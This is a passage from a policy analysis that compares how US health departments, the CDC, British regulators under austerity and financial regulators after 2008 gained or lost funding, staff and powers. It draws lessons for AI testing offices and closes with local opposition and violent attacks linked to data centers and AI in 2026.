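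Health departments also replaced most of the people they lost. Wei and colleagues analyzed Census Bureau figures showing 201,551 state and local government health employees in 2019 and 206,452 in 2023. They also cite another estimate, in which public health employment rose from 206,500 in 2019 to about 239,000 in 2022. The two estimates differ on how much the workforce grew, and the Census count includes ambulance crews and mental health staff, but neither shows a collapse. Even by the larger estimate, staffing only returned to its level before the 2008 recession, although the population had grown since. Recent graduates also lack the experience of staff who have handled several outbreaks.

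Emergency federal money probably paid for part of the growth, but it was hard to turn into permanent capacity, according to an article republished by the Big Cities Health Coalition. The CDC Foundation, a charity that supports the CDC, had hired temporary workers for health departments. By the time a larger, five-year fund arrived, most of their contracts had expired and many had found other jobs. Candidates who wanted security were wary of fixed-term jobs, and some governments capped permanent hiring even when federal money was available. Some officials in Missouri and Michigan refused to spend any COVID-19 money on health departments because of the backlash.

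In March 2025 the federal health department canceled about $11 billion in pandemic grants to states and localities before they were due to end. The grants were much of the remaining emergency money. A court blocked the cancellation in the states that sued.

A government frightened by an AI incident could repeat this mistake by making a large two-year grant that pays for computing time and contractors but few permanent engineers.

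### Limits on legal powers

By September 2021, at least 26 states had permanently limited public health powers, according to KFF Health News' *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic*. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2023) at Temple University later counted every state bill on emergency health authority between January 2021 and May 2022. Legislators introduced 1,531 such bills and enacted 191 of them. Many bills fall into more than one of these categories:

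| What the bill would do | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate particular measures, such as masks, vaccination or closures | 1,197 | 163 |
| Limit emergency authority | 539 | 65 |
| Stop localities from taking an emergency measure | 177 | 30 |
| Limit enforcement of federal health emergency laws | 27 | 5 |

Anderson and colleagues used a narrower definition, counting only public health bills from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned COVID-19. Of 373 bills, 68 passed, none of them in a state where different parties controlled the two chambers. Bills with sponsors from both parties passed 46 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for bills with sponsors from only one. Anderson and colleagues suspect that many of the failed bills were political statements that their sponsors did not expect to become law.

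The high failure rate of these bills offers limited reassurance, because American legislatures reject most bills on most subjects and a single law is enough to remove a power. Twenty-five states passed a total of 65 laws limiting emergency authority, while only 12 states passed laws to strengthen it.

Some of the limits on emergency powers may have been improvements, though. States had written their emergency laws for short, local events such as a bioterrorist attack, and most of those laws did not clearly allow long restrictions on large groups of people, according to a medical journal analysis summarized in Stanford Law School's *States Adopt Dangerous Legal Reforms Undercutting Public Health Emergency Powers*. Requiring a legislative vote before a governor could extend an order for months arguably fixed a defect in those laws, and it might even have made the next order more legitimate.

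Other laws went much further. WHDH's *Most states have cut back public health powers amid pandemic* reports that Karen Sullivan, a Montana health officer, lost the power to order quarantines and feared what would happen in future measles outbreaks. South Carolina barred state and local governments, including school districts, from requiring COVID-19 vaccination. Anderson and colleagues conclude that many states became less prepared for a health emergency, and that only a handful of the new laws were meant to improve the response to the next one.

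### Trust in the CDC by party

Two series of polls have tracked trust in the CDC through the pandemic and the change of government in 2025. KFF asks whether people trust the agency for reliable information about vaccines, while Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026) asks whether they trust its health recommendations. Some of the KFF figures for 2023 and 2025 come from Audacy's *Trust in the CDC is at its lowest in 5 years*.

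| Share who trust the CDC | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, September 2023 | 63% | 88% | – | 40% |
| KFF, September 2025 | 50% | 64% | 47% | 39% |
| KFF, January 2026 | 47% | 55% | 46% | 43% |
| Harvard, spring 2025 | 77% | 92% | 77% | 63% |
| Harvard, March–April 2026 | 50% | 34% | 47% | 67% |

KFF's figures show a steep fall in trust in the CDC among Republicans by 2023. In the Harvard series, however, overall trust stayed between 74 and 78 percent from 2022 to 2025, according to PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*, and nearly two thirds of Republicans still trusted the agency in spring 2025. The difference in wording probably matters a great deal, because someone who distrusts the CDC on vaccines may still follow its advice on food poisoning.

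Polls show that Democrats' trust in the CDC collapsed after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in 2025. It fell 58 points in a year in the Harvard poll, while Republicans' trust fell 50 points between 2020 and 2023 in KFF's polls. Gillian SteelFisher, who directs Harvard's polling program, told PBS that trust in public health institutions had never before fallen so far so quickly. Brian Castrucci, whose foundation paid for the Harvard poll, wondered whether Republicans' support would drop further under another Democratic president. If it did, the CDC would be politicized, with trust in it depending mainly on which party held the White House.

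Many Americans, however, still accept a compulsory health rule as legitimate although they have stopped trusting the federal agency whose advice helped to shape it. In the Harvard poll, 77 percent of adults, including most Republicans, said that parents should have to vaccinate their children before sending them to school, nearly the same share as in every year since 2021. State and local health departments also kept more of the public's trust than the federal agency did, at 66 and 70 percent of adults.

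### The CDC in 2025 and 2026

The federal government began laying off CDC employees in spring 2025, as part of cuts across the civil service. In June, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee of outside experts that advises the agency on vaccines and appointed replacements. He said this was necessary to restore public trust.

On August 8, 2025, a man who blamed a COVID-19 vaccine for his poor health fired hundreds of shots at the CDC's headquarters. He killed a police officer, David Rose, and hit several of the agency's buildings.

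Later that month, the administration fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, over disagreements about vaccine policy. The Senate had confirmed her a month earlier. Two acting directors followed, and the second, Jay Bhattacharya, ran the National Institutes of Health at the same time. The Senate confirmed Erica Schwartz as director on August 5, 2026, by 51 votes to 44, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Senate confirms Erica Schwartz as CDC director* (2026). Her deputy and chief medical officer, Jennifer Shuford, announced that she would leave on November 12 to spend more time with her family, according to CBS News' *CDC Chief Medical Officer Jennifer Shuford stepping down in November*.

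The CDC had 12,705 civil service employees in March 2025 and about 8,895 active ones in May 2026, a fall of 30 percent. These figures, the best estimate of its staff losses, come from an analysis that the employees' union confirmed, reported in CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency*. More employees retired (857) or quit (837) than were laid off (572). Another 271 were on paid leave because a court order had delayed their dismissal. The health department did not endorse the figures but said the agency's new leaders were reviewing its structure.

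Staff losses varied across the agency. Two offices closed and 98 percent of the human resources staff left, according to Mother Jones' *Union* (2026). The centers for respiratory diseases and for emerging infections each lost about 17 percent of their employees, a much smaller share than the agency as a whole lost. But only one of the 11 people who were center directors in March 2025 was still in the job, and acting directors ran most of the other centers. These figures come from New York Times reporting summarized in Common Dreams' *Trump and RFK Jr.'s Gutting of CDC 'Should Terrify Everyone,' Advocates Say*. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists the directorship of the influenza division as vacant.

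Congress did more to protect the CDC's funding than its staff. In 2025 the president asked for large cuts and for a new agency that would put $20 billion of health programs under Kennedy's control. Congress refused, and by October 2026 it was clearly going to refuse again, according to Faust's *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again* (2026). But Associated Press' *CDC Has Zombie Programs* (2026) reports that programs Congress had funded, on Alzheimer's disease, drowning and rape prevention, lacked the staff to function. Democrats called this illegal. In October the CDC was still hiring more slowly than other health agencies, according to the union analysis in ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). The CDC has lost nearly all its human resources staff, which may make it harder to recruit.

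The CDC's advice has suffered too. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the administration cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommends routine vaccination for all children. Kennedy predicted that the change would rebuild trust. Among people who had heard about it, 53 percent told KFF that it lowered their trust in federal health agencies, and 14 percent said it raised their trust. Mother Jones reports that, as of September 2026, the vaccine committee had not met all year and the CDC had made no recommendation on a flu vaccine that regulators had approved in August.

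### Public anger and the politicians who used it

Public anger by itself did limited damage to these agencies. It made officials' lives miserable, contributed to an unknown number of the 222 departures, and led to a murder. But most health departments kept their leaders, and the total number of state and local health employees held steady or grew.

The lasting losses required decisions by politicians. Voters' anger about lockdowns encouraged state legislators to limit health officers' powers. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group with corporate backing, also helped legislators by writing a model bill to restrict emergency powers. That bill appears to have inspired dozens of state bills, according to the review that WHDH published. Which bills passed then depended largely on party control.

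Anger over the pandemic explains even less of the staff loss at the CDC. The whole federal workforce shrank by 19.4 percent over the same period. Had the CDC shrunk at that rate, it would have lost about 2,470 working employees instead of 3,810. About two thirds of its loss therefore matches the decline across federal agencies, many of which had no role in school closures. The remaining third could reflect hostility to the CDC, but also better job offers elsewhere or the kinds of contracts its employees had.

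Anger may still have been necessary for some of what followed. Kennedy could dismiss the vaccine advisers with little political risk because so many Republicans already distrusted the CDC on vaccines. Dismissing them in 2019, when hardly anyone had heard of the committee, would have gained a politician little. The distrust left over from 2020 and 2021 was still useful to a politician in 2025, long after the mask mandates had ended. A government could likewise keep its AI testing office through a period of unrest and lose it several years later.

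Trust in the CDC also fell most after the political intervention, among people who had defended the agency. In the usual claim about unrest, an agency's loss of legitimacy leads to political attacks on it. At the CDC, cause and effect were partly reversed, because a change of leadership reduced supporters' trust in the agency without clearly winning back its critics.

### How far the comparison extends to AI testers

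An AI testing office is much less exposed to public anger than a health department was in 2020. It gives no orders to the public, and most people have never heard of such offices. A worker who loses a job to AI will probably blame the employer or the company that made the model before blaming the testers. Local officials who approve data centers are easier to find and have already received threats.

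This protection could disappear quickly if the office's findings led a government to withdraw a popular AI system. Millions of people might lose a tool they used every day for work or companionship because of a danger they could not see. They might blame the testers even if the testers had no say in the decision, just as many rural health officers were blamed for mask rules they had no say in. The testers' advice would also change, perhaps more often than the CDC's did, because a model that passes its tests in March can become dangerous in June when somebody finds a better way to use it. The office would be in a better position if it explained this before its first widely known finding rather than afterwards.

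Obscurity also leaves an agency with fewer defenders. The CDC pays for programs in every state, which gives members of Congress from both parties a reason to defend its budget. An AI testing office has no such base of support. Few voters would notice if it closed, and the companies it tests would notice first.

AI developers make the politics of AI testing different from those of public health. A finding that a leading model can help design a pathogen might reduce its developer's value by billions of dollars. The testers' opponents would therefore include investors and lobbyists, who would be more likely to promote legislation like the model bill on emergency powers than to demonstrate outside someone's house. They might not need a law, though. Legislators had to vote to take quarantine powers away from health officers, but developers who submit models for testing voluntarily can stop doing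 so.

Losing staff can also do more damage to a small agency than to a large one. The CDC lost 3,810 working employees and could still staff its main disease centers, though poorly. An AI testing office of sixty that lost staff at the same rate would lose 18 people, possibly including everyone who knew how to test for biological risks. Because AI companies are eager to hire testers, these staff could also leave more easily than county health officers, many of whom stayed in their posts despite threats.

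## Regulators' budgets after the 2008 financial crisis

A regulator can lose funding because the government is short of money, even if the regulator has angered no one. After the 2008 financial crisis Britain had a large public deficit, and the coalition government that took office in May 2010 set out to close it mainly by cutting spending. The Environment Agency, which polices pollution and waste in England, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which inspects workplaces across Great Britain, had played no part in the crisis. Over the following decade, both lost more than half of their government grants after adjusting for inflation.

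### The Environment Agency

Fees from regulated companies fund the Agency's compliance work, such as monitoring permits, while a government grant funds its enforcement against criminals and serious offenders (Losse, 2022, *What the NAO's analysis of the enforcement of environmental standards and regulations*). The Agency may not spend the fees on enforcement, so a smaller grant mainly affects its ability to pursue people who break the rules.

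This table shows cash figures from the National Audit Office's *Environmental compliance and enforcement* (2022), converted to 2020 prices with the consumer price index. Ring-fenced money is money the government reserves for particular projects, such as tackling waste crime.

| Financial year | Core grant for environmental protection (£m) | Core and ring-fenced grant (£m) | Prosecutions of companies and other organizations |
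|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 142 | 146 | 495 |
| 2011–12 | 120 | 135 | 295 |
| 2012–13 | 112 | 127 | 119 |
| 2013–14 | 99 | 113 | 198 |
| 2014–15 | 84 | 109 | 118 |
| 2015–16 | 64 | 87 | 94 |
| 2016–17 | 59 | 82 | 126 |
| 2017–18 | 35 | 58 | 52 |
| 2018–19 | 28 | 53 | 41 |
| 2019–20 | 23 | 62 | 60 |
| 2020–21 | 23 | 56 | 17 |

The core grant fell by 84 percent and the whole grant by 62 percent. Other counts give different amounts but also show a steep fall. According to figures The Times obtained, reposted in East Devon Watch's *Funds for river pollution worse than a decade ago* (2023), the grant fell from £152 million in 2010–11 to £70 million in 2018–19, then recovered to as much as £142 million in 2022–23. After inflation, the 2022–23 grant was still about 30 percent below the 2010–11 grant.

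In an answer to Parliament, published in Parallel Parliament's *Environment Agency* (2024), the government said that the Agency's total funding had risen from £1.3 billion in 2010–11 to £2.1 billion in 2024–25, a real increase of just over £250 million. The Agency also builds and maintains flood defenses, so its total funding can rise while its funding for regulation falls. A government's total spending on AI could hide cuts to oversight in the same way.

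Prosecutions fell by more than 95 percent, but the loss of funding does not explain the timing well. They dropped from 787 in 2007–08 to 495 in 2010–11, before the cuts, and to 119 by 2012–13, when the core grant had lost only about a fifth of its value. The Agency regards prosecution as slow and expensive and reserves it for blatant criminality, preferring notices and civil penalties for other offenses. The average fine was about £5,000 in the five years to 2014–15 and about £18,000 in the next five. That rise would make sense if the Agency was dropping minor cases, but new sentencing guidelines in 2014 also raised fines.

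Staffing held up better than the grant. The National Audit Office counted 230 enforcement staff in 2016 and 294 in 2022, while compliance staff rose from 2,514 to 2,711. Ring-fenced money for waste crime, which reached £10 million a year, probably paid for some of the enforcement posts. Yet before the pandemic, the Agency's prosecutions of organizations over waste had fallen to around 50 a year, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into government's actions to combat waste crime in England*, which suggests that money was no longer the only constraint.

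### The Health and Safety Executive

In October 2010 the government announced that it would cut HSE's funding by 35 percent by 2015, as Personnel Today's *Unions slam 35% cut to HSE budget* reported. The cash and staff figures below come from the House of Commons Library, as reported by The Independent.

| | 2009–10 | 2017–18 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government grant, in 2020 prices | £300m | £142m | −53% |
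| All staff | 3,702 | 2,501 | −32% |
| Inspectors | 1,495 | 978 | −35% |

In 2014 nuclear safety moved from HSE to a separate regulator, so raw comparisons with earlier years can exaggerate HSE's losses. Prospect, the inspectors' union, used like-for-like figures and still found that funding in 2021–22 was 43 percent below its 2009–10 level in real terms and that staff numbers had fallen by 35 percent since 2010. The grant had started to recover by then, rising from £126 million in 2019 to £185 million in 2022 without adjusting for inflation, according to British Safety Council's *A perfect storm*.

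HSE made up part of the loss by charging firms. Since 2012, firms found in serious breach of the law have had to pay for the inspector's time. By 2019–20, income and cost recovery supplied £95.4 million of the £230.9 million HSE spent, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *HSE annual report and accounts 2019/2020*. HSE completed 355 prosecutions that year and won convictions in 95 percent of them.

Tombs's *Covid at Work* reports that inspections by HSE's main field division fell by 38 percent between 2010 and 2019, to 18,052 a year. The Open University's *Dangerous Times* gives the same percentage for 2010 to 2016, so if both are right, nearly all of the decline came in the first six years. The decline was partly deliberate. In March 2011 ministers announced that HSE would carry out a third fewer proactive inspections and concentrate on dangerous industries, and in January 2012 Prime Minister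 David Cameron promised to kill off what he called the health and safety culture. A government with more money but the same views might have cut inspections too. According to Parallel Parliament, the government later told Parliament that new ways of working had kept HSE effective with fewer inspectors, although it also gave HSE an extra £14 million during the pandemic.

### Why regulators lose money early

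Governments short of money protect the services voters would miss at once. In its 2010 spending review, the UK government protected the health service and schools, so other departments had to take larger cuts. If a government wants to cut total spending by 10 percent but exempts 60 percent of it, it has to cut the rest by 25 percent. The environment department's budget fell by about 45 percent in real terms between 2009–10 and 2018–19, compared with around 20 percent across government.

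Within a department, an inspectorate is an easy target for cuts because nobody can see what it prevents. People notice when a hospital closes and patients are turned away, but not when an inspector's visit stops a factory from poisoning a river.

The costs also come later and fall on other people. Suppose a minister abolishes an inspection team that costs £2 million a year. Illegal dumping spreads slowly, and from the fifth year landowners and councils spend £5 million a year clearing it up. The department's accounts show a saving of £8 million over the first four years, by which time the minister has probably moved on. The accounts may never show the cost of the clean-up. Something like this seems to have happened at the Environment Agency, where the National Audit Office's *Environmental regulation* (2026) found that earlier decisions to cut certain inspections had not always taken adequate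 account of the total cost, including cleaning up afterwards.

Unions defended HSE immediately, and the construction union pointed out that six building workers had died in the week of the spending review. But unions were also fighting cuts to jobs, pay and pensions across the public sector, and the businesses HSE inspected had little reason to campaign for more visits. People whom inspections save from injury don't know it, so they can't organize to defend the inspectorate.

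An AI testing office has all of these weaknesses. If it finds a dangerous capability and the developer fixes the problem before release, the public sees only an ordinary product launch.

### Whether the cuts caused harm

It is much easier to show that enforcement shrank than that anyone was hurt as a result. The Independent's *Environment Agency funding cut by 50% over past decade* links the smaller grant to rising sewage spills, as many campaigners do. But water companies fitted monitors to most of their storm overflows during the same period, so recorded spills would have risen even if rivers were getting no dirtier. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee warned that illegal waste sites had outstripped the Agency's enforcement powers (Envirotec, *Environmental regulation system "not working as well as it should"*, 2026). That failure is serious, but the law and the profits from waste crime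 may be as much to blame as the budget.

Some outcomes improved while the grant fell. Between 2010 and 2020, emissions of nitrogen oxides from sites the Agency regulates dropped by 69 percent and those of sulfur oxides by 86 percent. Companies' fees, which had not collapsed, paid for monitoring these sites. But of 569 serious pollution incidents in 2023, 54 percent came from sites or activities that needed no permit. Deaths from accidents at work stayed roughly level through the 2010s, at around 140 a year. Diseases caused by dust or asbestos can take decades to appear, so accident figures alone can't show whether workplaces became less safe.

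The best evidence of damage concerns regulators' ability to detect problems, though such cuts also remove records that would show whether they did harm. The National Audit Office describes cases in which missing inspection and environmental data affected the Agency's ability to detect significant harm. Natural England, the government's wildlife agency, abandoned its six-year cycle of checks on protected sites, partly because it no longer had the capacity, and could not tell auditors how far it had fallen behind.

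A good study would compare places that lost many inspections with similar places that lost few, using measurements that did not depend on the inspectors. Neither regulator has done much work of this kind. The National Audit Office found in 2026 that the Environment Agency had made only partial progress in assessing whether its activities worked, because it had not prioritized this when money was tight. It also found that Natural England had not evaluated its regulatory work for several years. After the Agency increased its farm inspections, the share of inspected farms breaking environmental rules fell from 49 percent in 2022 to 42 percent in 2024. Inspections may have improved farmers' behavior, or inspectors may have visited farms that were already more compliant.

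### The regulators that grew

Financial regulation expanded in the same years because of the same crisis. In July 2010, three months before Britain announced HSE's cut, President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act. It required large banks to undergo yearly stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. It also gave the government a procedure for winding down failing financial companies and brought the market in swaps (contracts to exchange payments tied to, for example, an interest rate) under federal supervision for the first time.

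The Act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans, a job that seven agencies had previously shared. Congress expected banks to lobby to underfund the CFPB, so it kept the agency out of the annual budget. The CFPB's director instead asks the Federal Reserve for whatever the agency reasonably needs, up to a cap that the Act set at 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Opponents argued that this arrangement unconstitutionally bypassed Congress's control of spending, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2024 by seven votes to two. By early 2025 the CFPB had about 1,700 employees.

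In April 2013, Britain replaced its Financial Services Authority, which had supervised the banks before the crash, with two bodies. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. Levies on the financial industry pay for both. The FCA needed £432 million in its first year and £755 million in 2024–25, an increase of nearly 30 percent after inflation. Some of that growth reflects new duties, notably supervising consumer credit from 2014.

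### Closeness to the crisis and source of funds

Unlike the Environment Agency and HSE, financial regulators dealt with what had gone wrong, and most did not depend on a yearly grant. Comparing only these two groups would not show which difference mattered, but two other cases help to separate the two.

The first is the Environment Agency's own fee income. Like the agency's grant, it was unrelated to the banking crisis. Income from fees and charges rose from £294 million in 2015–16 to £338 million in 2020–21, about 6 percent after inflation, while the core grant lost almost two thirds of its value. The second is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American agency that Dodd-Frank put in charge of most of the swaps market. Its work was closely tied to the crisis, but Congress votes on its budget each year.

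| | Government grant or yearly vote | Fees, levies or the central bank |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the crisis | Environment Agency core grant: down 84% in real terms over ten years | Environment Agency charges: up 6% in real terms over five years |
| Close to the crisis | Commodity Futures Trading Commission: up from $169m in 2010 to $205m in 2012, but the president had asked for $308m | FCA levies: up nearly 30% in real terms over eleven years; CFPB: created from nothing |

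Both differences seem to have mattered, though four cases are too few to say how much. Regulators close to the crisis gained new powers and some new money. Funding that didn't depend on the yearly budget continued after legislators had lost interest or changed their minds.

Funding regulators through fees did not guarantee good supervision. Levies on firms had also paid for the Financial Services Authority, which admitted in 2008 that it had supervised Northern Rock badly before the bank suffered a run and needed rescuing. The authority could have charged firms more to fund extra supervisors, but hardly anyone in politics wanted it to before the crash. Politicians can also keep control over how much a fee-funded regulator spends. The US Securities and Exchange Commission collects enough from transactions to cover its budget, but Congress still sets its spending limit.

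A protected source of funds also does little for an agency whose director does not want the money. The CFPB's funding arrangement had withstood more than a decade of hostile budget proposals. But in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop nearly all their work and asked the Federal Reserve for nothing for the next quarter. That July, Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 to 6.5 percent.

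The main AI testers are funded more like HSE's inspectors than like the FCA. The Commerce Department's testing center depends on yearly appropriations by Congress, and UK AISI on money its parent department gives it from the general budget. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces rules on general-purpose models, draws on the EU budget. In a recession, all three would compete for money with hospitals and unemployment benefits.

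How relevant AI testers' work seemed to a crisis would depend on the cause. If an AI system helped cause a deadly accident, their work would seem as relevant as bank supervision did in 2009. After mass layoffs, governments might see a team that tests models for biological risks as a place to save money.

Developers could easily afford a levy. A charge of 0.05 percent on combined revenue of $100 billion, for example, would raise $50 million a year. The EU already charges very large online platforms for their own supervision. But a levy on frontier AI would have perhaps half a dozen important payers, and the regulator could lose a fifth of its income if one moved its business elsewhere or stopped training frontier models. The FCA bills tens of thousands of firms, so it can offend any one of them without risking much of its income. A government also cannot easily charge companies for tests they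 take voluntarily, so a levy would probably have to come with a legal duty to be tested.

### Budget cuts and disorder

The British cuts were not a response to unrest. The government announced the cuts to HSE's budget in October 2010, ten months before riots spread from London to other English cities and more than five years before the vote to leave the European Union. Some evidence suggests that cuts contributed to unrest.

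In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth studied 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. For each country and year, they counted the riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions reported in the New York Times. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents in years when public spending rose as a share of GDP. Moderate cuts did not change that average, but it rose to 2.7 when cuts exceeded 3 percent of GDP and to about 4 when they reached 5 percent. Tax increases had hardly any effect.

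Recessions could produce both cuts and riots, so Ponticelli and Voth controlled for economic growth and for lasting differences between countries. A spending cut larger by one standard deviation, or 2.5 percent of GDP, then went with 0.16 more incidents per 10 million people, compared with an average of 0.72. Much as the trade studies used imports to other countries, they also used other countries' earlier spending changes as an instrument, on the theory that governments copy their neighbors. For country i in year t, they calculated

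Zᵢₜ = Σⱼ (Δgⱼ,ₜ₋₁ / dᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ (1 / dᵢⱼ)

Here Δgⱼ,ₜ₋₁ is the previous year's change in spending in country j, as a percentage of GDP, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two capitals. If one neighbor 500 kilometers away cut spending by 2 points and another 1,000 kilometers away cut it by 0.5, the nearer one gets twice the weight and Z is −1.5. On average, a country's own spending changed by about half of Z a year later.

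With this instrument, the same 2.5-point cut produced 1.7 more incidents per 10 million people, about ten times the first estimate. The researchers suggest that the first estimate is too low because politicians avoid cuts when they expect trouble. That is plausible, but a gap this large is also a reason for caution. In the most demanding version of the test, neighbors' cuts predicted a country's own cuts only just well enough for the method to be reliable. Neighbors may also share economic troubles that the controls for growth miss, and a foreign newspaper may report more strikes from a country whose austerity is already in the news. However, the link between cuts and unrest also appeared in two other databases of protests.

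It is unclear whether the link between spending cuts and unrest depends on democracy. Ponticelli and Voth (2011), an earlier version of the article, found similar responses in democracies and autocracies, while the later article found a clear link only in full democracies. The 2011 version also reported that governments quickly reversed cuts that had led to unrest. Such reversals would not necessarily help regulators, because people protest over pensions and public jobs. For example, the Environment Agency's core grant fell by £94 million a year in cash, less than 0.01% of GDP, without causing riots.

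The main evidence on electoral revolt comes from the economist Thiemo Fetzer's work on British welfare cuts. The cuts cost the average working-age adult £914 a year in Blackpool, a poor seaside town, but only about £177 in the City of London. *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer, 2019) used every type of election since 2000 to compare how hard-hit and less affected places changed in their support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the EU. It also followed individuals over time to see whether their politics changed when a particular reform affected them.

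In districts with an average loss from the cuts, UKIP's share of the vote was 3.6 points higher in the 2014 European elections and 11.6 points higher in the last local elections before the referendum, according to Equally Ours' *University of Warwick working paper*. *Had austerity not happened* (Fetzer, 2018) reports that people affected by the cuts also became more likely to say that public officials did not care about them. Leave won with 52 percent. In LSE's *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit* (2019), Fetzer attributed 6 to 11 points of that to protest votes caused by austerity, and even 6 points would have been enough to change the result.

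Critics have replied that UKIP and Leave voters supported austerity. Fetzer answers that most Leave voters, about 35 of the 52 points by his estimate, had always opposed the EU, and that his argument concerns the working-age people who joined them. A harder problem is that welfare cuts took most from places with many claimants, where industry had often been declining for decades. Voters there might have turned to UKIP after 2010 anyway, once immigration had become a bigger issue and the Liberal Democrats, the usual home for protest votes, had joined the government. Following individuals over time reduces this problem but does not remove it. Fetzer's description of the link between austerity and UKIP support also became more cautious, from "strongly and causally associated" in the working paper (Fetzer 2018) to "a significant association" in the published abstract.

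The spending cuts took grant money from regulators and, if Fetzer is even partly right, later helped bring about a referendum result that gave the same agencies more to do. An independent review of environmental regulation in 2025 listed leaving the EU, along with scarce resources, among the reasons the system was working badly.

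## Conflict over data centers in American towns, 2025–2026

The fight over data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, is the closest thing so far to unrest caused by AI itself. It is more direct evidence of how people will react to AI than pandemics or trade shocks are. Residents complain mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and lost farmland, and less about jobs. Developers usually need permission to build from town councils and planning boards, whose members often serve part-time and live near the people they have angered.

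### How much the opposition has stopped

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counts the data centers that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) gives the project's results for two periods. The monthly figures below are calculated from those results.

| | May 2024 – March 2025 | March – June 2025 |
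|---|---|---|
| Projects blocked | 6 | 8 |
| Projects delayed | 10 | 9 |
| Value of these projects | $64 billion | $98 billion |
| Value per month | about $6 billion | about $33 billion |

Opponents stopped or delayed about as many projects in three months as in the previous eleven. But companies were also proposing many more. By August 2025, spending on data center construction had already passed the total for all of 2024. A single $17 billion development near Atlanta accounts for more than a sixth of the dollar total for those three months, and the county had only paused construction for 180 days.

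Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that local governments had enacted more than 300 bans by November 2026, but that only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, had been delayed. Companies still expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. The three delays are hard to reconcile with the 33 projects in the table. The lower figure may cover only delays caused by formal bans, while Data Center Watch includes projects that stalled for other reasons after residents objected. Neither count would include any projects that companies decided not to propose because of a ban.

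The United States has more than 35,000 municipalities and townships, so 300 bans affect fewer than one in a hundred. Opposition to data centers is much more widespread. An August 2026 survey by the news site Heatmap found that 75 percent of Americans opposed building them in their communities, as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports. In an Ohio poll cited in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), 55 percent of respondents did.

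### The November 2026 ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected an extra review of certain industrial projects. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a full-year count by the election website Ballotpedia, in which 46 of 47 decided measures went against development.

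Most of the measures voters passed against data centers are narrower than Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) suggests. The article says that voters in every state but North Dakota either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. The New Republic counts at least six outright bans. Many of the other measures apply only to large facilities, typically those that draw more than 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days. One Kansas community passed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can lift.

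State law often protects projects that already have approval, so a data center may be built even after residents vote against it. A National Law Review article advising developers and investors predicts that approved sites will become more valuable because they will face less new competition. OpenAI and Anthropic are also looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under the new caps. A J.P. Morgan strategist quoted by Cameron expects longer negotiations and higher costs, but notes that earlier attempts to slow construction had been temporary or "struggled to advance".

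### The attacks of April 2026

Shortly before 1 a.m. on April 6, 2026, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis city councilor Ron Gibson's home while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data center in Gibson's district, which he had publicly supported. Police had arrested nobody by late October, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026).

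On April 10, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set the gate on fire. Prosecutors allege that the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, and that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters with kerosene and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. They also allege that he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to federal explosives charges and to state charges that include two counts of attempted murder.

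The two attacks seem to have had different motives. The Indianapolis note was about data centers, while the document in the Altman case was about AI's threat to humanity. The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads* reports that Moreno-Gama once asked on the online forum of the protest group Stop AI whether he could discuss violence there. According to the group, its moderators told him such posts would get him banned, and he never came back.

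McCabe (2026) examined the record of violence against AI in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Neither attack killed anyone, but Exame reports that CSIS classifies both as terrorism because the attackers meant to kill and to intimidate a wider public for a political purpose. CSIS found no coordinated campaign, no organization behind the attacks, no links between the attackers, and no evidence that separate attackers were inspiring one another. ICCT, a counterterrorism research center in The Hague, looked at incidents in more than one country. It saw some coordination but thought it misleading to call the incidents a coordinated transnational campaign.

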